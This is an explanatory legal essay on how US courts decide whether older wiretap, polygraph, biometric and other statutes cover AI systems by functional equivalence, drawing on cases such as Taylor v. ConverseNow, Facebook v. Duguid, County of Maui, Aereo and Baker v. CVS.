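# How Courts Apply Older Statutes to AI Systems by Functional Equivalence

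## The older statutes and how a suit under them proceeds

Courts in the United States are deciding whether laws written for telephone taps, polygraphs, fingerprint scanners and credit bureaus also cover artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Because legislatures did not write these statutes with AI in mind, plaintiffs argue functional equivalence, meaning that a statute covers a new system if the system does the same job as something the statute already covers, however it works. Judges have given mixed answers, mostly early in a case, before any facts have been proved.

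Eliza Taylor of Oakland, California, telephoned a Domino's in Delano to order a delivery. An automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's, and she gave it her order, name, address and credit card details. The voice was an AI assistant run by ConverseNow Technologies, which answers calls for restaurants. Taylor says she believed that Domino's was the only other party on the line. In January 2025 she sued ConverseNow under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a wiretapping law from 1967. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused on August 11, 2025 to dismiss the case but did not decide whether ConverseNow had broken the law. No court is now likely to decide that, because the company agreed to settle in June 2026, as the legal news service MLex reported in *ConverseNow settles proposed privacy class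 action in US over AI agents* (2026).

### What legislatures passed these laws to stop

Massachusetts became the first state to restrict lie detectors at work when its legislature, the General Court, passed *An Act prohibiting the use of lie detector tests by employers* (1959). Employers had been using the polygraph to combat theft by staff. Critics objected that nervousness could produce the bodily reactions it measured as easily as guilt could, and that it frightened people into confessing. Lampert (1964), in *Lie Detectors*, quoted John Larson, one of the machine's creators, calling it in many uses "a psychological third degree aimed at extorting confessions". The present law, *Section 19B*, binds employers and their agents and protects applicants as well as employees. It carries criminal fines, and anyone aggrieved by a violation may sue, alone or on behalf of others in the same position.

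The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 restricts private employers' use of lie detector tests. It exempts federal, state and local governments and allows polygraphs in limited cases, such as hiring security guards. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008), the department can seek injunctions and impose civil penalties, and employees and applicants can bring their own suits within three years.

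Congress passed the Wiretap Act in 1968 to stop people from secretly intercepting telephone calls, and extended it to electronic messages in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) of 1986. The Wiretap Act applies to private people and companies as well as officials, and lets people sue when someone unlawfully intercepts their communications. An interception is generally lawful if one party to the conversation consents (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*).

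CIPA is stricter because it generally requires the consent of everyone on the line. California's legislators worried in 1967 that new eavesdropping devices threatened personal liberty, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 690* (2026). The act makes it a crime for anyone to wiretap (section 631) or secretly record confidential conversations (section 632), and it lets injured people sue. In 2015 the legislature added a ban on unauthorized pen registers, devices that log the numbers a telephone dials. A bill that the governor signed on September 30, 2026 ended private suits under that ban over websites and apps. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026), the state attorney general can still enforce the ban, and private plaintiffs can still sue under the other parts of CIPA.

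Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008, when shops were trying out payment by fingerprint. A customer can replace a stolen card but not a stolen fingerprint. BIPA applies to private companies but not government agencies. It requires a company to give notice and get written consent before collecting biometric identifiers such as face scans or voiceprints, and it gives any person aggrieved by a violation the right to sue.

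Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970 in response to credit bureaus that kept files on people who could neither see them nor correct mistakes in them. The act binds the companies that compile reports about consumers, the businesses that supply them with information, and the lenders, landlords and employers who use the reports. Consumers may sue under the act, and federal agencies also enforce it.

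Three federal laws against discrimination matter most for hiring software: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (race, color, religion, sex and national origin), the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. They cover employment agencies and employers above a certain size. A rejected applicant must file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission before suing.

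The computer-access laws are the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and a California counterpart. Legislators aimed them at hackers, and they are primarily criminal laws, but a person who suffers loss from unauthorized access can also bring a civil suit. *Old Statutes, New Targets* (2026), a survey by the law firm ZwillGen, describes how plaintiffs now use such laws against AI developers that copy data from websites in bulk.

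### From complaint to appeal

A suit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what happened and which law it broke. The allegations need only be plausible at this stage. In October 2026, for example, a plaintiff alleged that software from the company Pegasystems secretly listens to a bank's customer service calls, according to Law360's *Pega's Hidden AI Tool Listens To US Bank Calls, Suit Says*. A plaintiff at this point has not seen how the system works internally and has to rely on what the company has published. Taylor took her account of ConverseNow's learning system from the company's website and privacy policy. Early rulings on AI products therefore often rest on marketing copy, which may overstate what the software does.

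The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor, and decides whether they support a plausible claim. A judge who rules for the plaintiff may conclude that the statute can cover a system that works as alleged, but does not decide whether the system actually works that way.

A ruling for the defendant may be just as provisional, since judges normally let plaintiffs amend their complaints. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, a federal judge found the allegations against Salesforce's chat software insufficient in 2023. In 2024, the same court accepted that the company could be a third party to the conversations because the plaintiffs had added detail on how Salesforce used the chats to train its AI models.

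Federal courts can also dismiss a case for lack of standing, which means the plaintiff has not shown a concrete harm. In July 2026 a federal court in California dismissed *Thele v. Google* on this ground. The suit concerned the AI model Gemini's access to Gmail, Chat and Meet. Bleicher and Landis report that the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini actually accessed. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint. A dismissal for lack of standing does not decide what the statute covers. State courts can be less strict about standing, which probably explains why the plaintiff in another voice-agent case, *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, filed in state court and pleaded no federal claim.

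If the complaint survives, the parties exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that the judge can grant only if the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. This is the first stage at which the court considers evidence of what the software did, rather than allegations about it. Most rulings on AI under the older statutes have come before this stage.

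Many of these suits are class actions, in which one or a few people sue for everyone in the same position. A judge must first certify the class, which depends on whether the members' claims are alike enough to try together. An Illinois state judge certified a class of people who used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, in a BIPA case where the evidence pointed to between 2.6 and 3.9 million users in the state, according to Mondaq's *Illinois State Court Grants Certification of BIPA Class*. Certification greatly increased Apple's potential liability but did not settle whether Siri collects anything that BIPA covers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit over hiring software, a federal court in May 2025 granted preliminary certification of a "collective", a looser grouping that people must choose to join. The collective could cover hundreds of millions of rejected applications.

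At trial a jury or judge decides the disputed facts, and the verdict binds the parties. Companies have strong reasons to settle before trial, and a settlement produces no ruling on whether the statute applied. In the best-known AI case under a lie detector law, the pharmacy chain CVS reached a tentative settlement in July 2024 with a job applicant who had sued over AI analysis of his video interview, HR Dive reported.

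A class settlement needs a judge's approval, and an appeals court can undo it. On July 13, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, threw out the settlement of the BIPA claims against Clearview AI, the maker of a face-recognition database. According to Mealey's Data Privacy Report (2026), the judges found that members of the nationwide class had lacked their own representative and lawyer when the negotiators gave larger shares to four state subclasses. The court objected to how the parties had divided the money, so its decision does not help determine what counts as a biometric identifier.

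Appeals mostly have to wait for a final judgment. When a judge dismisses a case for good, the plaintiff can appeal at once, but a company that loses its motion to dismiss ordinarily cannot appeal yet and must either go through costly evidence-gathering or settle. Rulings that extend an old statute to an AI system are therefore the least likely to reach a higher court soon. Judges can permit an earlier appeal on a single legal question, but this is uncommon.

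### What one district judge's ruling is worth

A ruling by a judge of a federal district court, the trial level, does not bind other district judges, or the same judge in a later case. Decisions of a federal court of appeals bind the district courts in its circuit on questions of federal law. A state's highest court has final authority on the meaning of that state's statutes, such as CIPA or BIPA, even when a federal judge hears the case. If that court has not decided the question, the federal judge has to predict what it would hold.

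Taylor's case shows how much freedom this leaves judges. ConverseNow could be liable for wiretapping only if it was an outsider to the conversation between Taylor and Domino's. Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California acknowledged that courts had split over how to decide this. She described two competing tests, mentioned a third approach in a footnote, and adopted the test she agreed with. ConverseNow had relied on a 2021 decision from her own court that took a different approach, and another judge might well have ruled for the company on the same facts.

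The situation is similar for pen registers. In July 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found no published California appellate decision on whether the pen register ban covers software, and "very divergent results" among federal courts and state trial courts. Most federal judges in California had nonetheless followed the reasoning of a single 2023 district court decision, *Greenley v. Kochava*. Such rulings don't bind other judges but can persuade them, and a long run of them is fair evidence of how the next judge is likely to rule, though one appellate decision could override them all.

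### Why plaintiffs choose these laws

A plaintiff needs a law that lets private people sue, and many laws that seem a closer fit do not. Only the government can enforce the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on deceptive business practices. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 regulates in detail how companies handle personal data but leaves nearly all enforcement to the state. CIPA, which is half a century older, lets an injured person sue.

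CIPA also provides statutory damages, a fixed sum for each violation that a plaintiff can claim without proving any financial loss. Few callers could show that an AI order-taker cost them money. But ConverseNow processes millions of conversations a month, and even a modest sum multiplied by a fraction of those calls is enough to make a company consider settling. The Massachusetts lie detector law and BIPA similarly set minimum awards. The discrimination and computer-access laws offer no fixed sum per violation, so plaintiffs must choose them for other reasons, mainly how closely the alleged wrong matches what they forbid.

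The third reason is that Congress has passed no general statute on liability for AI. States have moved faster, with California, Colorado and Texas working on their own laws, according to WilmerHale's *Year in Review* for 2025. So someone who objects to an AI system must usually find an existing law that fits.

People disagree about how far this amounts to abuse. The business group behind the 2026 pen register bill counted about 600 CIPA suits against California businesses in early 2025 and 4,000 about 18 months later. The group is an interested party, and most of the surge concerned advertising trackers on websites, not AI. The Assembly committee agreed that lawyers had exploited the pen register ban on a large scale, but it thought that wiretapping and recording claims often involved serious intrusions, and it persuaded the bill's author to leave the sections on those claims unchanged.

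### Four waves of suits

Plaintiffs' firms used older statutes against other technologies before AI. Saladrigas and Farley (2025), in *Up Next in Privacy Litigation*, date the first wave to 2020, when firms used wiretap laws against session replay, software that records a visitor's clicks and mouse movements on a website. Hundreds of class actions followed, mostly in Florida and California. The same firms then targeted website chatbots, and later tracking pixels, snippets of code that monitor what a visitor does and can link it to a social media account. Saladrigas and Farley, whose own firm defends companies in such cases, are critical of the pattern they describe, in which lawyers pick a common technology, search for a statute that might cover it, and file in bulk once a test case survives.

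The test case for AI call tools was *Ambriz v. Google*, filed in late 2023 over a product that transcribes customer service calls and suggests replies to the human agent. The suit survived a motion to dismiss in February 2025, after at least one amendment to the complaint, and by July plaintiffs had filed several similar suits within a single month. Both of the tests that Judge Illston weighed in Taylor's case came from earlier session replay cases, which concerned software that recorded people browsing websites.

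The next suits concerned meeting notetakers. Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* discusses claims against two makers of transcription software, Otter.ai and Granola. Granola allegedly captures audio directly from its user's microphone and speakers, so the other people in the meeting see no sign of it.

Claims under the Massachusetts lie detector law were rare until a job applicant sued in 2023, according to Kokodis and Melnick in *Massachusetts Employers*. Suits have surged since then, but most allege that job applications lacked a notice the law requires, which can happen without any use of AI.

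The 2026 pen register reform is already changing the website cases. *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* (Pan, Kiefer and Landis, 2026) reports that firms are moving to section 631 of CIPA, the federal Wiretap Act and California's computer-access law. Section 631, which is also central to the AI call cases, is harder to plead because the plaintiff must allege that someone intercepted the contents of a communication in transit. The governor's signing letter urged legislators to revisit other parts of CIPA, but their 2025 attempt to amend section 631 stalled.

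## The functional equivalence argument, premise by premise

Plaintiffs who sue over AI under these statutes make much the same argument whichever statute they choose. It has four premises:

1. Wording: the legislature defined what the statute covers by its function, or ended a list of examples with an open clause such as "any other device".
2. Performance: the AI system performs that function.
3. Difference: the ways in which the AI system differs from the older device do not matter to the statute's purpose.
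4. Exceptions: no exception in the statute applies.

If all four hold, the statute covers the system. A defendant has to defeat only one.

Judges can usually decide the wording premise on a motion to dismiss, because the evidence is the statute's text, dictionaries from the period, neighboring sections and legislative history. Section 631 of CIPA, for instance, applies to a person who taps a line with a machine "or in any other manner". The premise fails if the legislature specified how a device must work as well as what it must do. It can also fail if the listed examples limit the open clause to things of the same sort.

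Whether an AI system performs the function at issue is a question of fact, which a plaintiff must eventually prove with product documents, tests, source code or engineers' testimony. Much depends on how broadly the parties describe the function. A great deal of hiring software performs a polygraph's function if that function is to assess whether someone is trustworthy, but almost none does if it is to detect lies from pulse and sweat. Lawyers on each side therefore argue for the description that helps their client, and the judge's choice of description often largely decides the case.

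The evidence on the difference premise is the harm legislators wanted to prevent and the practical results of the plaintiff's reading. A defendant can show that its technology avoids that harm, or that the plaintiff's reading would also cover ordinary products that nobody thinks the legislature meant to regulate.

The party that relies on an exception usually has to prove that it applies, with contracts, consent notices or recordings. Many exceptions in the older statutes describe people, such as a participant in the conversation or a telephone company's staff. So the question of equivalence can come up again when the defendant argues that its AI system does the job of someone the legislature exempted.

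### Neighboring arguments

In some cases, a court can apply an older statute's wording to AI directly, without comparing the software to an older device. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991, a federal law against nuisance calls, restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". An AI-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, and the Federal Communications Commission took that view in 2024.

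Functional equivalence also differs from an appeal to purpose against the text. A plaintiff arguing functional equivalence claims that the statute's words can cover the new system, and uses the statute's purpose to show that the remaining differences are unimportant. A plaintiff appealing to purpose against the text asks the court to cover something the words exclude, because the legislature would have wanted it covered. Judges often disagree about which argument a plaintiff is making.

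Courts have more freedom with the common law than with statutes because judges developed the common law themselves. A judge can revise a common-law rule, such as one on negligence, to cover a new machine, but can apply a statute to that machine only if the statute's wording allows it.

### An airplane and a text message

Prosecutors charged William McBoyle with having a stolen Waco airplane moved from Illinois to Oklahoma in October 1926, according to Judge Phillips's appeals court opinion in *McBoyle v. United States*. He received three years in prison under the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act of 1919, which defined "motor vehicle" to include cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An airplane propels itself and does not run on rails, and a thief can take one across a state line as easily as a car.

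The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1931. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "vehicle" in everyday speech suggests something that moves on land, and that the statute's listed examples all moved on land. Airplanes were well known in 1919, but the congressional reports and debates did not mention them. Holmes refused to extend the statute "simply because it may seem to us that a similar policy applies". He also wrote that a criminal law should give fair warning in language that ordinary people understand. The same concern underlies the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favor.

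Holmes's reasoning helps AI companies because CIPA and the Massachusetts lie detector law are also criminal statutes. Holmes also noted that Congress could have mentioned airplanes in the 1919 debates and did not, but this point applies less well to AI. California's legislators could not have mentioned AI phone agents in 1967, so their silence is weak evidence that they meant to exclude them.

The Court refused a similar request ninety years later, in a civil case that had ended on a motion to dismiss. Noah Duguid, who had never had a Facebook account, kept receiving texts warning him that someone had logged in to one. He sued under the TCPA, which restricts calls to cell phones made with an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer. Congress defined an autodialer as equipment able to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and to dial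 them. Facebook's system stored numbers and texted them automatically, but it did not use such a generator.

Duguid argued that the generator requirement applied only to equipment that produces numbers, not to equipment that stores them. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), Justice Sonia Sotomayor rejected this reading for eight justices. She pointed to the definition's grammar and the comma before its final phrase. She wrote that Congress had defined an autodialer both by what it must do and by "how it must do it". The definition also fitted the harms Congress had identified, since machines dialing at random could reach emergency lines, and machines dialing in sequence could tie up every line at a business. Duguid's reading would have covered almost every modern cell phone.

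Duguid also relied on Congress's broad aim of protecting privacy and warned that number generators were becoming obsolete. Sotomayor accepted that Congress was concerned about intrusive telemarketing in general, but not that it had therefore adopted a broad definition. If the definition was out of date, Duguid's quarrel was with Congress. The U.S. Supreme Court's official summary is blunter than the opinion: the Court "cannot rewrite the TCPA to update it for modern technology".

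A *University of Miami Law Review* commentary on *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* objects that the Court could have adopted the appeals court's broader reading without rewriting the statute. That is a fair point about the grammar, which was debatable enough that several appeals courts disagreed about it. But it does not answer the objection that ordinary cell phones would have counted as autodialers, a result that would have been hard to avoid on any reading that did not require a number generator.

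Duguid argued that the statute excludes cell phones because they need a human to operate them, while true autodialers do not. In a footnote, the Court replied that all devices need some human intervention, and it declined to decide "how much automation is too much". A plaintiff who argues that a statute covers an AI agent because it acts with little human direction risks the same answer if the legislature did not make autonomy the test.

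### Sewage and television

The phrase "functional equivalent" is best known from a pollution case. Maui County, Hawaii, pumped about 4 million gallons of partly treated sewage a day into four wells, and the sewage traveled about half a mile through groundwater to the Pacific. The Clean Water Act requires a permit for adding pollutants to navigable waters "from any point source", such as a pipe or well. Environmental groups sued in 2012 and won summary judgment. The county argued that it needed no permit because the pollution reached the ocean from the groundwater rather than from the wells.

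In *County of Maui v. Hawaii Wildlife Fund* (2020), Justice Stephen Breyer held for six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court that the Clean Water Act requires a permit for a direct discharge or its "functional equivalent", meaning a discharge that "reaches the same result through roughly similar means". This test was a middle ground between the county's reading and the lower court's. Under the county's reading, the owner of a pipe that emptied into the sea could avoid the permit by moving the pipe back a few yards. The lower court's reading was too broad because it required a permit whenever pollution was "fairly traceable" to a point source. That could include pollution that took a century to travel 250 miles underground, even though Congress had left most groundwater regulation to the states.

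He listed seven factors that might matter, including how long the pollution takes to arrive, how far it travels, and how much it changes on the way. Time and distance would usually count most. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting with Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected that the Court had departed from the text and not said how equivalent a discharge must be. Justice Samuel Alito, in a separate dissent, summed up the Court's advice to lower courts as "Muddle through as best you can." *Defining, Supporting, and Scoping an Impact-Based Approach to Maui's "Functional Equivalence" Standard* (Grillo Avila, 2022) also calls the phrase ambiguous and the list of factors incomplete.

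The trial court was able to apply the test. On July 15, 2021, in *Hawaii Wildlife Fund et al v. County of Maui*, Judge Susan Oki Mollway granted summary judgment to the environmental groups after weighing the Supreme Court's factors and one she added, the volume of the discharge. Monitors at a few seep vents had detected less than 2 percent of the wastewater, but according to her order, that alone came to tens of thousands of gallons entering the ocean every day. The performance premise held because the groups had measurements, which plaintiffs in AI cases have rarely had a chance to obtain.

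*Maui* gives AI plaintiffs less support than its phrase "functional equivalent" suggests. Nobody disputed that the county's wells were point sources. The Court was interpreting the word "from", so it asked whether an indirect route was close enough to a direct one, not whether a new kind of machine counted as an old kind. It required roughly similar means as well as the same result, so software that reaches a polygraph's result in a completely different way would not obviously pass. Breyer was also reassured that judges had broad discretion to set low penalties when a polluter could reasonably have thought it needed no permit. Judges have less discretion under a statute with fixed damages, like CIPA, so an uncertain test is more costly for defendants.

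A closer precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Broadcasting Cos. v. Aereo* (2014), which did concern a new machine. Aereo let subscribers watch broadcast television almost live over the internet. It kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber chose a program, the system assigned them an antenna, made a separate copy of the program, and streamed that copy only to them. Television companies sued for copyright infringement and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop while the case continued, but the lower courts refused.

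Under the Copyright Act of 1976, a company needs permission to "perform" a work publicly, which includes transmitting it to the public "by means of any device or process". Aereo argued that it only supplied equipment and that its subscribers did the performing. It also argued that its transmissions were private because each went to one person.

The act's history weakened Aereo's case. In 1968 and 1974 the Supreme Court had held that cable systems, which picked up broadcasts with large antennas and sent them to subscribers' homes by wire, did not perform the programs they carried. Congress rewrote the act in 1976 largely to overturn those rulings. Breyer, writing for six justices, found that Aereo had an "overwhelming likeness" to the cable companies that Congress had targeted. Cable systems transmitted constantly, while Aereo's system did nothing until a subscriber chose a program, but Breyer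 thought this difference unimportant because it was "invisible to subscriber and broadcaster alike". He also treated the individual antennas and copies as behind-the-scenes details that did not change what Aereo sold or what viewers saw.

Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He argued that a company performs a work only if it chooses the content, as a video-on-demand service does, and he compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers library cards. Under the heading "Guilt By Resemblance", he wrote that Congress may have wanted to reach cable systems, but the Court had to apply the words Congress used, which did not cover everything that looked like cable television. He also objected that the majority had not explained how much resemblance was enough. If the test was whether a service offered live television, Aereo could escape it by making subscribers wait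 until each broadcast had ended. Scalia thought Aereo's conduct probably should not be allowed, but he considered closing loopholes a job for Congress.

*Aereo* is the most useful of the four cases to plaintiffs suing over AI, because the majority compared the services from the customer's side and dismissed the engineering differences. A caller who tells a pizza restaurant her address has the same experience whether a hidden person or hidden software is listening. The same comparison can hurt plaintiffs, because a job applicant wired to a polygraph knows what is happening and may be frightened into confessing, while one whose recorded interview is scored by software may notice nothing.

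Congress had amended the statute specifically to reach cable systems, so the majority knew exactly what Aereo had to resemble. Many AI plaintiffs have no comparable amendment to rely on. The Court called its holding limited and declined to decide how the act applied to cloud storage. Scalia's copy shop analogy is close to the defense AI vendors now use when they describe their software as a tool their clients operate.

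### When Aereo asked to be a cable company

Along with the burden, the 1976 act gave cable systems a benefit, a license under section 111 to retransmit broadcasts for fees set by law without negotiating with each copyright owner. After losing in the Supreme Court, Aereo argued that it must be a cable system and so was entitled to this license. The wording seemed to support Aereo. The act defines a cable system as a facility that carries broadcasts to paying subscribers by "wires, cables, microwave, or other communications channels", and the internet is plausibly one of those other channels.

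The Copyright Office did not accept that Aereo qualified as a cable system under section 111. In October 2014 Judge Alison Nathan of the federal district court in Manhattan also rejected Aereo's argument and issued a preliminary injunction. She reasoned that resembling a cable system for the purpose of performing a work did not make Aereo a cable system under that section. Aereo filed for bankruptcy the next month.

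In 2015, however, Judge George Wu of the federal district court in Los Angeles ruled that a similar service, FilmOn, could qualify for the license, and allowed an immediate appeal. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed in *Fox Television Stations v. Aereokiller* (2017). It found the definition ambiguous and followed the Copyright Office, which had long held that internet services were not eligible.

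These companies therefore had the legal burdens of a cable system without the license that made the burdens bearable. The outcome is defensible because the two provisions are separate and Congress could have had different reasons for each. But AI companies could face a similar result. If a court treats an AI vendor as the equivalent of a wiretapper, and the vendor asks for the exemptions that wiretap laws give telephone companies, the court can treat that request as a new question that depends on the wording of the exemptions.

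### The dispute over technology-neutral laws

Legislators often try to avoid these problems with technology-neutral wording, which names a function rather than a particular machine. Scholars disagree about whether this is wise.

Paul Ohm, a law professor, opposed technology neutrality in *The Argument Against Technology Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). A surveillance law that names a technology eventually goes out of date, and legislators then have to decide how much surveillance to allow with the newer technology. A neutral law automatically applies the old compromise to the newer technology, even if it is much cheaper or more intrusive.

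Birnhack (2012), in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, doubts that neutral laws are really neutral. He argues that even legislators who name no technology have a picture of one in mind, which new technologies expose. He proposes reading older laws to uncover that picture. Holmes did something similar with "vehicle". The picture behind a 1967 wiretapping law is probably of a person secretly attaching a device to someone else's telephone line. It is unclear whether that picture still fits when software answers the call itself.

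Lyria Bennett Moses, in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), separates several problems often lumped together as law falling behind technology. In one, it is unclear whether an existing rule applies to something new. In another, the rule's scope is clear but now too broad or too narrow for its purpose. Courts can resolve the first problem by interpreting the rule, but the second usually requires legislation.

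Much of the debate concerns copyright. *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (Greenberg 2016) argued that supposedly neutral rules favor established companies over innovators. It proposed that Congress grant rights in specific categories of technology and give an agency a larger role in updating them. New technologies that fitted no category would get a compulsory license, which would let them operate without the copyright owner's permission. This would have helped a company like Aereo. Greenberg's worry about established companies applies only partly to AI suits. The plaintiffs in those suits are mostly callers, job applicants and website visitors rather than established companies, but a large vendor can survive a settlement that would ruin a small one.

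Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, agreed with much of this but blamed some of the faults on judges who did not apply neutrality faithfully. Craig (2016), in *Technological Neutrality*, defended neutrality but rejected the common assumption that it means extending every existing right to each new technology. In her view, courts and legislators have to readjust the balance of interests as circumstances change.

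Litigants tend to be less consistent. Duke University Libraries noted on its blog that publishers had demanded equal treatment for paper and digital copies when they sued Georgia State University over electronic course readings. But when equal treatment seemed to favor Aereo, Ralph Oman, a former head of the Copyright Office, argued on behalf of rights holders that new technologies should be presumed illegal until legislators had examined them.

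The main reply to the critics is that legislatures chose broad words to reach devices that did not exist yet. Congress wrote "any device or process" into the 1976 copyright law soon after the Supreme Court had left cable television outside the old one. A judge who limited those words to the devices of 1976 would undo that choice. *Duguid* supports this reply, even though the plaintiff lost. Sotomayor contrasted the narrow definition of an autodialer with the ban on artificial voices, which applies "irrespective of the type of technology used". Since Congress can write both kinds of rule, courts should respect the broad ones as much as the narrow ones.

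Orin Kerr, in *Applying the Fourth Amendment to the Internet, Part I*, makes a related argument that the constitutional limits on police searches should play the same role online as in the physical world. Courts may have to adapt the rule to the internet to achieve this. His argument is easier to accept for a constitution, which is very hard to amend, than for a statute that a legislature can revise.

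The reply is convincing when legislators described a harm that a new system still causes, such as secretly listening to a private conversation. It is weaker as a defense of every consequence of applying the statute. A legislator who voted for "any device" in 1967 expected new devices, but probably did not expect one company to handle millions of calls a month, each of which could lead to a claim for fixed damages.

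Leaving the matter to legislators, as Scalia and Sotomayor recommended, has a drawback too, because legislators can take years to act. Congress took eight years to reverse the first cable ruling. California took about three years after the 2023 ruling in *Greenley v. Kochava* to end private pen register suits over websites and apps.

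## What counts as a lie detector test

The Massachusetts lie detector law suits the functional equivalence argument better than most older statutes because legislators defined a lie detector test mainly by its purpose. Under section 19B, the test must use a polygraph "or any other device, mechanism, instrument or written examination". Someone must operate the device, or an examiner must use or interpret its results. The purpose must be to help detect deception, to verify truthfulness, or to give "a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty of an individual".

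The list of instruments excludes very little. Interview software is a device in the ordinary sense, and a questionnaire on a screen is a written examination. In *McBoyle*, every vehicle Congress had listed ran on land, so Holmes could read the statute to exclude airplanes. But a polygraph and a written examination share only the purpose an employer might use them for, so a defendant can hardly argue that the list covers only machines that measure the body.

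The definition also covers tests used for the purpose of "purporting" to help detect deception, so an employer cannot avoid the law by showing that its software fails to tell liars from honest people. The law covers the polygraph even though critics said it had the same flaw.

Plaintiffs have difficulty proving their claims because an applicant sees the questions and perhaps the vendor's advertising, but the employer's reasons for using the tool are in its own files. Nearly every dispute over AI and section 19B so far has involved this problem in some way.

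### The federal and California laws

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act has a narrower definition. It covers the polygraph, the deceptograph, the voice stress analyzer, the psychological stress evaluator and "any other similar device" used to give a diagnostic opinion about a person's honesty. The listed machines all measure the body or the voice for signs of lying. The word "similar" gives judges a reason to compare mechanisms as well as purposes. The Labor Department's regulations exclude written and oral honesty tests, even when a machine scores them.

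Software that reads emotion from an applicant's face and voice, known as affect screening, thus more plausibly counts as a lie detector under the federal act than software that grades a transcript. Hinkle's law journal note *The Modern Lie Detector* (2021) examined affect screening under the act when most scholars were studying hiring algorithms as a discrimination problem.

California's version, section 637.3 of CIPA, forbids anyone to use a system that examines or records "voice prints or other voice stress patterns" to determine whether a person's statements are true, unless that person has agreed in writing beforehand. An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater. The section is not limited to employers, so callers have used it to sue financial companies over voice authentication, in which software compares a caller's voice with a stored sample to confirm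 who is speaking.

The callers argue that someone who gives a name is making a statement, and that the software determines whether it is true. The words "voice prints" support this reading, since a voiceprint is mainly a means of identification. But legislators wrote "voice prints or *other* voice stress patterns", which suggests that they thought of a voiceprint as a record of stress that a lie detector could analyze. Authentication software also passes any caller whose voice matches, even one who gives a correct name and then lies about everything else. The callers' reading is possible, but it turns a law about judging truthfulness into one about checking identity.

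A change to HireVue's software, which interviews job applicants by video, shows how far the three laws differ. New England Biz Law Update's *Federal judge allows lawsuit against CVS to proceed* (2024), citing a 2023 story in *The Boston Globe*, reported that HireVue had stopped analyzing video and audio and now scored a written transcript of the answers. The change would probably take the product outside section 637.3, which concerns voices, and it would considerably weaken a federal claim. It would make almost no difference in Massachusetts, where a written examination can be a lie detector test.

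### Baker v. CVS

Brendan Baker applied to CVS for a supply chain job around January 2021. CVS had him record answers to a HireVue interview and did not hire him. His *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) lists questions that HireVue could ask candidates, including "What does integrity mean to you?" Another asks what they would do if they saw someone cheating on a test. A third asks whether they would report a coworker who falsified figures to look more productive, and whether it would matter that reporting could hurt their relationship with the coworker.

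According to the complaint, HireVue sent the recordings to Affectiva, a company whose AI infers emotions from faces and voices. Affectiva's software tracked signs such as fear, contempt and smirking. HireVue combined these with tone of voice and eye contact to assess how well the candidate would fit in at CVS, and gave CVS an "employability" score.

None of this directly established that anyone was looking for lies, so Baker's lawyers relied on what HireVue had published. The company had written that video interviews could help employers "scale your lie detection" and "screen out embellishers". It had mentioned "an innate sense of integrity and honor" in describing a conscientious employee, and in one of its patents it had listed honesty and integrity among the competencies an interview might cover.

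The lawyers took much of their account of the software from Hinkle's note, including the statement that HireVue had used facial expressions "up until recently". The note appeared in 2021, the year Baker applied, so it is unclear whether the software analyzed his face. The case never reached the stage where evidence from HireVue could have answered that question.

CVS asked the court to dismiss only the claim that its application form lacked the notice, required by section 19B, that lie detector tests are unlawful in Massachusetts hiring. It argued that individuals could not sue over a missing notice and that Baker had suffered no concrete harm. Judge Patti Saris of the federal district court in Massachusetts rejected both arguments on February 16, 2024. In *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation* (FindLaw), she noted that the law lets people sue over any violation of subsection (2), which includes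 the notice rule.

On harm, she reasoned that the notice "would have primed [Baker] to view the interview more critically", although it would not have told him that the HireVue interview was a lie detector test. Baker said he would have refused the interview if he had known what it was. In a footnote, she added that applicants who never took the interview might be in a different position.

Lawyers have sometimes overstated this ruling. Judge Saris did not decide whether the video interview was a lie detector test, because CVS had not challenged that claim. Yet Morgan Lewis' *Class Action Litigation Over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025), an alert to employers, says that the court in a recent federal case, apparently *Baker*, "found" that a video interview technology met the definition. Judge Saris's remark about the notice can mislead readers who forget that she was assuming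 Baker's allegations were true.

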